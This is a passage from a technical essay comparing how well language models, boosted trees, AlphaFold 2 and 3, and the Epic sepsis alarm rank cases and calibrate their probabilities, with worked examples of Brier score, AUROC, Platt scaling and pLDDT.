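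The trees were trained on past patients at the same hospital. The language models received one patient's data as text and output a probability. In a second version, the prompt also included up to five similar patients with their outcomes.

| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier score | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |
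| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with similar patients | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5 with similar patients | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |

The trees did best on every measure, but they had advantages unrelated to being predictive models. They were trained on thousands of local outcomes. On the discharge task, Brown and colleagues had also picked 15 of the inputs because they helped a preliminary set of boosted trees. These inputs came from audit logs, which record how staff use the electronic records. Trees can learn from examples how such a number relates to discharge, whereas a language model without examples has to guess.

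### How a useless forecast gets a good Brier score

GPT-3.5's result on intensive care looks contradictory. Its Brier score of 0.06 is close to the trees' 0.042 and much better than GPT-4's 0.219, yet its AUROC of 0.517 means that it ranked patients hardly better than a coin toss. The explanation is that low forecasts score well when events are rare. Suppose that 5% of patients move to intensive care:

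| Forecast | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for everyone | 0.05 × 1² = 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 5% for everyone | 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475 | 0.5 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 60% for those who will move, 40% for the rest | 0.4² = 0.16 | 1 |

The last forecaster ranks patients perfectly but has a Brier score more than three times as high as that of someone who always predicts 5%. GPT-3.5 could have scored about 0.06 by giving almost everyone a probability near zero. GPT-4's scores on the discharge task are about the same as those from always answering 50%.

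A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a constant forecast. If q is the event rate, the best constant forecast scores q(1 − q), and the improvement over it is

skill = 1 − Brier score / [q(1 − q)]

At an event rate of 5%, a Brier score of 0.042 is 12% better than forecasting a 5% risk for every patient, and a score of 0.06 is 26% worse.

The same calculation changes the meaning of some recent results. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, trained BioGPT, a language model for biomedical text, to output a patient's risk from a clinical note. They then retrained its final layers with extra loss terms meant to reduce overconfidence. The Brier score improved on all five tasks, but a constant forecast at the event rate would have done better on every one:

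| Outcome | Event rate | Constant forecast | Ordinary training | CURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.038 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| More than a day in intensive care | 2.50% | 0.024 | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

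The model was far from useless, since its AUROC for death within seven days was 0.892. Its probabilities were probably too high because of the training loss, which gave extra weight to the rare outcome. If each death counts w times and the true risk is q, the expected log loss is lowest at

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If a patient's true risk is 1% and events are weighted 99 times as heavily as non-events, the output that minimizes the training loss is 50%. Weighting can help a model learn from rare events, but it removes the reason to expect calibrated probabilities. This model's probabilities were poor even though it is predictive.

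### Fifteen language models and one narrow win

Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, compared 15 language models with six trained predictors on seven outcomes for intensive-care patients. They left the trained predictors at their default settings, which if anything favoured the language models. Only one language model, Google's Gemini-2-Flash, beat the best trained predictor on any outcome, scoring 0.854 against 0.847 at predicting admission to intensive care within 12 hours of arrival.

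That score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises what share of flagged patients really have the event as the model flags more patients. Random guessing would score about 0.695, the event rate here, so 0.854 is less impressive than it looks. On AUROC, the same model scored 0.646, below the best trained predictor's 0.734.

The gap between the two kinds of model was smaller for death in hospital than for readmission within 30 days. For death in hospital, the best language model had an AUROC of 0.870 on MIMIC-III, compared with 0.909 for the best trained predictor. For readmission, the language models scored between 0.43 and 0.52, no better than chance, while logistic regression scored 0.733. The benchmark measured ranking and classification but not calibration.

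### Newer models rank well but get the base rate wrong

A test from October 2026 separates ranking from calibration more clearly. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with nine billion parameters, that other developers had trained to answer structured questions. They adapted it to medicine with notes from MIMIC-IV to produce the MedJev model. A program computes the probability of "yes" directly from the model's scores for the possible answers, without the model writing any text.

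MedJev predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of a stay with an AUROC of 0.926, without any training on that task. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, scored 0.902 after training on up to 1,000 labelled patients. The difference could be due to chance, because few patients died. MedJev had also been trained on notes from the same hospital, so it had some exposure to local data. But Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.899 without MedJev's extra training, so a small general-purpose model can roughly match XGBoost at this task when XGBoost has only that many patients to train on.

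MedJev's probabilities were much worse than its ranking. Its average forecast was a 31% risk of death, but only 2.6% of the patients died, and its ECE was 0.286. Qwen3.5-9B was worse still, at 0.426. Lee and colleagues corrected MedJev with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to local patients with known outcomes:

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

If a is 1, the correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Dividing the odds by 17, for example, turns a forecast of 31% into 2.6%, one of 50% into 5.6% and one of 90% into 35%. As long as a is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. ECE fell to about 0.03 with 50 labelled patients and to 0.007 with the full set.

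XGBoost ranked patients better than MedJev when the outcome depended on how the hospital works. It predicted admission at emergency triage with an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.745 for MedJev, and needed only about 200 labelled patients to match MedJev. Lee and colleagues suggest that death depends mainly on how ill a patient is, whereas admission also depends on local policy and resources. This could also explain why the language models in REACT-LLM predicted readmission so poorly.

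Other tests from late 2026 also found better ranking than calibration. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that leading models gave realistic estimates of cancer survival without special training. But they generally performed worse than trained survival models, and their calibration was inadequate for most combinations of model, cancer and patient group. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested four language models on predicting whether cancer drug trials would be completed, rather than on patient outcomes. All four ranked the trials better than a trained tree model. Under one definition of completion, 94.1% of trials finished, and none of the models' raw forecasts beat the Brier score of 0.057 achieved by forecasting the same probability for every trial. After Platt scaling, all four beat it, scoring from 0.041 to 0.055. Some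 of the models' ranking ability may come from memory, since they may have read how older trials ended.

### Training a language model on outcomes

If trees do better because they learn from local outcomes, language models should improve when they learn from outcomes too. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) turned the notes from 702 hospital admissions into 6,900 yes/no questions. Another language model read each patient's notes up to a random moment and wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. In a separate step, it used the later notes to answer them.

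Turtel and colleagues used 6,400 of the questions to train gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. The model reasoned about each question and then stated a probability, and its reward was log loss with the sign reversed. They tested it on the other 500 questions:

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 24.8%, the event rate in training | – | 0.200 | 0.5 |
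| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.127 | 0.199 | 0.699 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.040 | 0.145 | 0.799 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.042 | 0.146 | 0.795 |

Before training, the model's Brier score was no better than that of a constant forecast. After training, its ranking and calibration were both much better. Post-training with other rewards often makes language models overconfident, but this model's reward was a proper scoring rule.

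GPT-5 did almost equally well without this training. With 500 questions, chance can easily move an AUROC by 0.02, so the difference between the two models is not meaningful. A stronger general model may make up for a lack of outcome data, although either model could have seen MIMIC-III records during pretraining. Turtel and colleagues, whose company supplies the training software, did not include a trained predictor such as boosted trees, so their test cannot show whether generative models or trained predictors are better.

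Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, did include such predictors. They used five collections of irregular hospital measurements, four to predict death and one to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. On one of the collections for predicting death:

| Model | Training on local outcomes? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | No | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | No | 0.839 |
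| Qwen3-4B, trained to output only the label | Yes | 0.864 |
| Best specialised predictor | Yes | 0.878 |

Training a small language model on patient outcomes closed most of the gap between it and the specialised predictors, and raised its score above that of a much stronger general model. For sepsis, GPT-5.1 scored 0.722, compared with 0.897 for the best specialised predictor. The comparison between the trained and prompted models is imperfect because the prompted models gave their probabilities as text, while the trained model's were taken from its token probabilities.

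### Asking for a reason first

The way researchers obtain a probability can also change it greatly. Jang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b whether each of 3,228 intensive-care patients would die. When the model answered immediately, its confidence ranged from 50% to nearly 100%. When it reasoned first, its confidence was at least 99.98% for every patient, so the probabilities were useless for deciding which patient to see first. In 72% of cases, the reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, that had already settled the answer.

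Sampling ten responses and counting how many predicted death gave a more graded risk estimate, with an AUROC of 0.760, but ECE was still 0.236. Telling the model to weigh the evidence for both outcomes lowered ECE to 0.205.

Jang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write out the evidence for survival and the evidence for death separately, then answer without stating a verdict first. After training on example explanations, its average ECE over the five collections was still 0.180. One likely reason is that they had repeated the rare outcomes in the training data, which has much the same effect as weighting them in the loss. A second training stage combined rewards for ranking patients correctly with log loss on the final answer, and ECE fell to 0.038. The average AUROC was 0.873, about the same as the best specialised predictor's 0.870. A language model can thus write out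 its reasoning and still give calibrated risks if it is trained to do both.

### Words, codes and numbers

Tests of language models against trees usually change the form of the input as well as the model. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) varied only the input, keeping the network and training procedure the same. It trained a language model on patient records that described each event in words, then again with a code replacing each description, as if "type 2 diabetes" had become "E11". With codes, the AUROC for predicting death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772. Scrambling the descriptions so that they no longer matched the events also substantially reduced performance on every task.

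A language model's advantage therefore comes largely from what it learned about the words in training. This helps little with numbers that have no familiar meaning, such as counts from an audit log. The layout of the data also matters. In REACT-LLM, one large open model scored up to 0.064 higher when the same data came as labelled fields rather than as a row of comma-separated values.

### When only the type of model differs

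*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) compared a transformer, XGBoost and logistic regression trained on the same patients. The transformer ranked patients best. After Platt scaling, all three models were well calibrated, and their calibration curves almost coincided. This suggests that a simple correction on local data can matter more for calibration than the choice of model, at least when all the models have been trained on local outcomes.

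Pretraining a predictive model does not remove the need for such data either. Tabular foundation models are pretrained on many tables so that they can make predictions about a new table without further training. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title using a simulation in which the true risks were known.

### Generating a patient's future

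A generative model can also learn from patient histories instead of ordinary text. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted the design of GPT-2 to sequences of diagnoses. They trained their model, Delphi-2M, on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It has only 2.2 million parameters, about the best size for that amount of data.

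Delphi-2M generates a possible future as follows:

1. From a person's age, sex, past diagnoses and habits such as smoking, the model outputs a daily rate for each of 1,256 possible events, mostly diagnoses, and for death.
2. A program adds up the rates and uses the total to draw a random waiting time until the next event.
3. It picks the event at random, in proportion to the rates.
4. It adds the event to the history and returns to step 1.

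The rates are also forecasts. A rate of 0.00003 per day, if it stays constant, means a risk of 1 − e^(−0.00003 × 365), or about 1.1%, over a year. Shmatko and colleagues compared predicted rates with observed cases in five-year age brackets and found that they matched closely. The average AUROC across diagnoses was about 0.76 for the next event and 0.70 for events ten years ahead.

A single sampled future is much less reliable than disease rates calculated across many sampled futures. When Shmatko and colleagues generated one future per person from the age of 60, about 17% of the diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone. After 20 years, less than 14% were correct. A calibrated model can generate histories that are mostly wrong because each is only one of many possible outcomes. Across the whole group, though, the sampled futures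 reproduced the rates of disease at ages 70 to 75 well.

A model that is well calibrated in one country may not be in another, because disease rates and diagnostic habits differ. Shmatko and colleagues therefore also validated Delphi-2M on registry data from 1.93 million people in Denmark, without changing its parameters. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, has trained a similar model, Comet, on records from many American healthcare organisations. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) reports that such models improve as they get larger.

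Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the single-disease risk scores doctors use, and it predicted death better than the risk scores they use for death. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood measurement, HbA1c, which was not among its inputs.

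## A before-and-after case: AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins, lets us compare two versions of a model from the same developer, whereas the hospital tests mostly compared models from different developers. Between the two versions, the developers replaced a part that output one answer with a part that generates samples. A protein is a chain of units called residues, and most chains fold into a particular shape. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Some stretches of chain, called intrinsically disordered regions, have no stable shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* cites an estimate that 37% to 50% of the residues in human proteins are disordered. Both versions of AlphaFold have to output coordinates for these regions, even though the right answer is that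 they have no fixed structure.

### From one structure to many samples

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how AlphaFold 2 works:

1. It compares the protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. Residues that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein.
2. The main network uses this comparison to build up a description of how each pair of residues is related.
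3. A structure module places all the residues at one point, then repeatedly moves and rotates them until the chain takes shape.

The training loss aligns the predicted and true structures at each residue in turn and measures how far the predicted atoms are from their true positions. The penalty grows with this distance up to a cap. As in regression, the model learns to give a single best estimate.

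AlphaFold 2 is not strictly a predictive model, because it outputs a whole structure rather than a label or a number. But it has a similar loss to a predictive model and also gives a single answer. Since AlphaFold 2 already output whole structures, comparing it with AlphaFold 3 tests the effect of sampling.

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module with a diffusion model, which removes noise from atom positions as an image generator does from pixels. During training, the model learns local chemistry by removing small amounts of noise and overall shape by removing large amounts. It usually produces 25 candidate structures, five from each of five random seeds, and a ranking formula selects one.

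The developers made this change partly because AlphaFold 3 also had to handle DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. The old module described each residue by angles specific to amino acids, and its training needed carefully tuned penalties for impossible geometry. Diffusion needs neither the angles nor the penalties, because every sample has sharp local detail even when the network is uncertain about where the atoms are.

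### Invented order

That sharpness is a drawback in disordered regions. AlphaFold 2 typically outputs them as long, ribbon-like loops, which users can recognise at a glance. AlphaFold 3's diffusion samples resemble the structures in its training data, so they can contain a neat helix or a compact fold where the real protein has neither. Users can't see the uncertainty in the shape of such a structure, just as they can't see it in the wording when a language model states an invented birthday.

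To reduce invented structure, Abramson and colleagues added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes, to the training data. Disordered regions usually appear as extended loops in these structures, and AlphaFold 3 learned to produce similar loops. They report that this "greatly reduced" the invented structure but did not eliminate it. They also made the ranking formula favour candidates with more surface exposed to water, because disordered chains are usually more exposed than folded ones.

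The model still used diffusion after this correction, so sampling alone does not determine how much structure it invents. The training data matter too.

AlphaFold 3's samples do not represent the range of possible outcomes, as the members of a good weather ensemble do. The protein cereblon is open on its own and closes when certain drug molecules bind to it. Abramson and colleagues generated ten samples of cereblon on its own, and all ten were closed. Anyone who took that agreement as a measure of confidence would have been misled, so AlphaFold 3 needs a separate confidence score.

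### What pLDDT measures

Both versions give a score called pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test. The test compares a predicted structure with a measured one. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains that the test takes the atoms within 15 ångströms of a given atom (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and checks whether the prediction preserves their distances from that atom to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The score is the average share of distances preserved across the four limits. If an atom has 20 neighbours and the prediction preserves 10, 14, 18 and 20 of the distances, the shares are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, and the score is 77.5.

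A new protein has no measured structure to compare the prediction with, so part of the network learns to predict the confidence score. In AlphaFold 2, this part learned from the structures that the model produced during training. AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model, which removes noise only once in each training step and so doesn't normally produce a finished structure during training. Abramson and colleagues therefore had AlphaFold 3 generate complete structures during training, using fewer and larger denoising steps than usual, and trained the confidence score on the errors in those structures.

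The confidence score comes from a predictive model that is attached to the structure generator but trained on a different objective. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, argues that this difference makes the score sensitive to errors that the diffusion model keeps making. In his view, scientists should judge the reliability of the whole workflow, including ranking and confidence scores, rather than just the generator.

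Users commonly read a pLDDT above 90 as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low and below 50 as very low. The score is not a probability, but it can be calibrated in a similar sense if structures with a predicted score of 80 really average about 80. Jumper and colleagues tested this for AlphaFold 2 on 10,795 protein chains released after its training data. The best-fitting line was

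actual score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

so chains with a pLDDT of 80 scored about 78.6 on average. The correlation was 0.76, which leaves room for large errors on individual chains.

A low score can mean that a protein is disordered, but it can also mean that the protein folds normally and the model lacks the information to predict how, because AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences.

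### Flagged inventions and mirror-image molecules

Abramson and colleagues say that AlphaFold 3's invented regions are "typically" marked as very low confidence, but they don't give a percentage. EMBL-EBI's training guide *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* says that these regions are quite rare and that their pLDDT is usually well below 50. It also warns that a low pLDDT is now the main sign of an invented region, because the ribbon-like appearance may be missing. AlphaFold 2 usually gave that visual warning, so someone who looks only at the shape of an AlphaFold 3 prediction may miss an invented region.

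AlphaFold 3 also makes errors in chirality. Many molecules are chiral, which means they exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. On PoseBusters, a benchmark of small molecules bound to proteins, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong chirality, even though its input included the correct form.

The ranking formula divided a candidate's score by 100 if the small molecule had a chirality error or overlapped with the protein. A candidate with the wrong chirality was therefore very unlikely to rank first unless nearly all 25 candidates had one of these faults. This suggests the remaining errors are systematic, and that drawing a few more samples would not remove most of them.

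AlphaFold 2 has no rate to compare with the 4.4%, because it does not predict the structures of small molecules. The 4.4% also does not measure invented structure in disordered regions.

### One residue in three?

*Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (Gopalan and Narayanan, 2025) compared AlphaFold 3's predictions for 72 proteins with DisProt, a database of disorder found in experiments, and found that 32% of residues did not match. The study included only proteins that were more than 75% disordered, so the figure does not apply to proteins in general.

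They classed 22% of all residues as hallucinations and the other 10% as mismatches that the protein's surroundings might explain. The 22% combines two opposite errors: high confidence where DisProt records disorder, and low confidence where it records order. Only the first kind could be invented structure, and the paper does not report how much of the 22% it makes up.

Gopalan and Narayanan also counted a residue as ordered whenever its pLDDT was above 70, without examining the predicted shape. An invented helix with a pLDDT of 40 would therefore count as a correct prediction of disorder, so their study cannot show how often invented structures receive low confidence. They acknowledge that a single threshold can be misleading.

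The 10% consists of residues that DisProt lists as disordered but able to fold in some circumstances, such as when they bind another molecule. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* also links high confidence in disordered regions to parts that fold on binding. DisProt had no information about such changes for 45 of the 72 proteins, so some of their mismatches may be in the 22% only because nobody had recorded that the region can fold.

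Gopalan and Narayanan remodelled 17 proteins with molecules they normally bind, and the classification stayed the same for 89% of residues. As with cereblon, AlphaFold 3 may often output the bound form even when the partner is missing. That structure would be wrong for the protein on its own, but it could still be correct for the bound protein.

### The two versions on the same proteins

Gopalan and Narayanan did not test AlphaFold 2, so their study cannot show whether diffusion made predictions worse. Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues (2025) tested both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 in *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3*, using 319 proteins whose disorder annotations were not public when developers built the competing methods. They counted a residue as ordered only if an experiment had revealed its position, which avoids treating gaps in DisProt as evidence of order.

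Mehdiabadi and colleagues first predicted disorder from how exposed each part of the structure was to water. The AUROC was 0.950 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.947 for AlphaFold 3, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they used low pLDDT instead, AlphaFold 2 ranked 11th among all methods and AlphaFold 3 ranked 13th. They inspected the structures and found that AlphaFold 3 often assigned regions higher confidence than AlphaFold 2 had.

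The change to diffusion therefore did little harm to disorder prediction overall. But exposure is a poor test for some invented structures, because a long helix that sticks out into the water is also exposed. AlphaFold 3 also had an advantage on this measure because its ranking formula gives higher scores to predictions with more exposed surface.

*AlphaFold3 and Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025), a presentation at the University of South Florida, also found that the two versions predict disorder in single proteins equally well from pLDDT. AlphaFold 3's predictions had a Matthews correlation of 0.693 with the true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The presentation concludes that this ability comes from the training data rather than the model's design.

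The success of the added training structures supports that conclusion, but those structures also make the agreement between versions weaker evidence than it seems. AlphaFold 3 learned to represent disorder partly from the output of an AlphaFold 2 model, so the two versions did not independently reach the same result from the same experiments.

For complexes of several proteins, the presentation found that AlphaFold 3 was about as accurate on average as AlphaFold 2, but its failures were less predictable. It measured accuracy with DockQ, which scores the contact between two proteins from 0 to 1. AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.563 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.571. Structural features of the complexes explained 42% of the variance in AlphaFold 3's scores, compared with 58% for AlphaFold 2.

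According to the presentation, users cannot tell from such features alone when AlphaFold 3 will fail. AlphaFold 2's failures were also hard to foresee. The features leave 42% of the variance unexplained for AlphaFold 2 and 58% for AlphaFold 3. If both sets of scores vary equally, the typical error in forecasting a score is about 1.18 times as large for AlphaFold 3 (√(0.58/0.42)), a smaller difference than the presentation's claim suggests. Users of AlphaFold 3 can also consult its confidence scores, which Abramson and colleagues found track the accuracy of contacts between molecules.

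Repeated runs help less, because in the presentation's tests AlphaFold 3 converged on the same structure from different random seeds whether that structure was right or wrong. Antibodies bound to their targets are an exception. Abramson and colleagues found that the top-ranked structure for these kept improving as they increased the number of seeds to 1,000.

### Confident errors without diffusion

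AlphaFold 2 can invent structure too. Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, made 78 artificial proteins by repeating a random sequence of 5 to 30 residues ten times. Both versions turned many of them into β-solenoids, in which the chain winds round like a coil:

| Result | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
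| β-solenoids among 78 predictions | 32 | 44 |
| Average pLDDT of the β-solenoids | 76.7 | 60.9 |
| β-solenoids with pLDDT above 80 | 16 | 2 |

Some of AlphaFold 2's confident structures had negative charges stacked inside, where they would repel one another. Pratt and colleagues simulated the motion of two such structures from a preliminary set, and both were unstable, while a natural β-solenoid stayed intact. Nobody has made these artificial proteins in a laboratory, so their true shapes are unknown. AlphaFold 3 produced more of the suspicious structures but was much less confident in them. A user who discarded every structure with a confidence score below 80 would have kept eight times as many suspicious structures from AlphaFold 2 as from AlphaFold 3.

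The problem also occurs in natural proteins. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) examined AlphaFold 2's predictions for human proteins with a score based on how tightly residues pack together. In 15.8% of the predictions, at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but looked physically implausible. Most of these residues were in long, bent helices. The score is itself a model trained on labels that Sarti and Cazals describe as inexact, so 15.8% is not a measured error rate. But they also found that AlphaFold 2 often predicted helices in regions that experiments had shown to be disordered.

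Rathkopf's definition of hallucination covers only generative models, so it excludes the false helices and solenoids that AlphaFold 2 produced. For a biologist, they cause the same problem as hallucinations. A model that outputs a whole structure can include false parts even without sampling, and AlphaFold 2 sometimes did so with higher confidence than AlphaFold 3.

### What else changed

It is tempting to attribute every difference between the versions to diffusion, but the developers changed much else at the same time:

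| Feature | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules covered | Proteins | Proteins, DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions |
| Latest experimental structures in training | April 2018 | September 2021 |
| Use of related sequences | Throughout the main network | Four small blocks near the start |
| Predicted structures added to training | AlphaFold 2's own confident predictions | Included predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer |
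| Final stage | One structure, fitted to the true positions | Diffusion samples, then ranking |
| Confidence score learned from | The structure output in training | Complete structures generated in fewer, larger steps |

Any of these changes could have affected the results. AlphaFold 3 was more confident than AlphaFold 2 in some disordered regions but less confident in artificial solenoids. Pratt and colleagues suggest that the new way of calculating pLDDT may explain the lower confidence in solenoids. AlphaFold 3 also predicts protein complexes in general more accurately than AlphaFold-Multimer, but it had newer data and a different main network. Abramson and colleagues had earlier found that simplifying AlphaFold 2's structure module had only a modest effect on accuracy, so the final stage may not be the main reason for the improvement.

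To isolate the effect of diffusion, developers would have to train two versions of one network on the same data, one with the old structure module and one with diffusion, and train both confidence scores on complete structures. They would also need to run this comparison with and without the added AlphaFold-Multimer predictions, because those predictions may hide how much spurious structure a diffusion model produces when trained only on experimental structures.

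## Observation of systems in use

Unlike controlled tests, records of systems in use include the people who use a model and the places where it runs, but many things vary at once. One of the most closely studied predictive systems is a sepsis alarm made by the hospital software company Epic.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It was a very simple model, a logistic regression trained with a penalty on large weights. But *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that several external validations found poor calibration and poor ranking. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse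 than chance, to 0.83.

One likely reason is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives them little new information. Using these orders as a predictor also makes the test partly circular. Under Sepsis-3, the standard definition, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection, and researchers identify suspected infections from recorded orders for a culture and antibiotics.

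Version 2, released in 2022, uses boosted trees with 66 inputs, and each health system can tune it on its own past patients. It scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems that had tuned version 2 and switched it on. To compare the sites, they set each alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

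| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2's AUROC also fell less than version 1's, by 0.01 to 0.03, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

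The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but only 20% of the patients it flagged there had sepsis, because so few patients there get it. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, and the model had separated patients equally well, about half of its alerts would have been correct.

The 60% figure also leaves out some cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the alarm caught about 54% of cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

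### Why a score of 37 is not a 37% risk

A doctor who read the score as a percentage risk of sepsis during the stay would have overestimated the average risk for alerted patients at all four hospitals. At Emory, an alert required a score of 37 or more, so on that reading at least 37% of alerted patients should have developed sepsis, but only 25% did. At MetroHealth, the threshold was 35 and 20% of alerted patients developed sepsis. The gap was smaller at Oregon, where the threshold was 29 and the rate 26%, and at Michigan, where they were 14 and 13%. Tuttle and colleagues note that the score is "not an absolute probability", so each hospital has to use its own records to find out what risk a given score corresponds to.

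Even calibrated forecasts can require different thresholds, so the range from 14 to 37 does not by itself prove miscalibration. Forecasters A and B were both perfectly calibrated, but A announced a 30% chance of rain every day, so a threshold of 31% would catch no rainy days. With B's forecasts, a threshold of 60% would catch 80% of them. The four health systems also had differently tuned versions of the model.

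But the range shows that hospitals cannot safely copy one another's thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have had more false alarms, though it would also have caught more cases.

### The same scores, counted per stay and per prediction

Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. They used the version without local tuning, and doctors did not see the scores. The result depended heavily on what they counted:

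| Unit of analysis | AUROC | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | 0.86 | 6 |
| Single prediction, sepsis within eight hours | 0.62 | 24 |

The per-stay analysis used one score for each patient. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. If a patient triggers alerts at hours 5, 20, 40 and 70 and develops sepsis at hour 72, the per-stay analysis counts one success. The per-prediction analysis counts the first three alerts as false, because no sepsis followed within eight hours.

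Taking the highest score can also favour the model by chance. For a patient with sepsis, a full eight-hour window contains 32 scores, whereas the median stay without sepsis lasted 4.7 hours, long enough for about 19. If all 51 scores were random, the highest would belong to the patient with sepsis 32 times out of 51, giving an AUROC of 0.63 for such pairs. The actual bias is hard to estimate because stays varied widely in length and many cases began within hours of arrival.

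Wong and colleagues also analysed single predictions and found higher AUROCs, from 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Local tuning may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the model could not score higher just by predicting more sepsis soon after arrival, when it is more common.

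Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one, to spare doctors repeated alarms. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alarm can mute the alert that would have come just before the sepsis.

### External validation and the calibration slope

Studies of the Epic alarm compare versions that differ in many ways. In PERICARE, a study at two hospitals in Istanbul, Erdoğan, Yeşil and colleagues instead trained ten models on the same inputs from the same 707 patients at one hospital, then tested them on 378 patients at the other (*External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models*, 2026). The models predicted death or a serious cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, within 30 days of surgery other than heart surgery. None of the models is in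 clinical use, but the study shows what can happen to a model's predicted probabilities when it is used at another hospital.

To check the probabilities, they used the calibration slope. An analyst fits this equation to the new patients:

log odds of the event = a + b × forecast log odds

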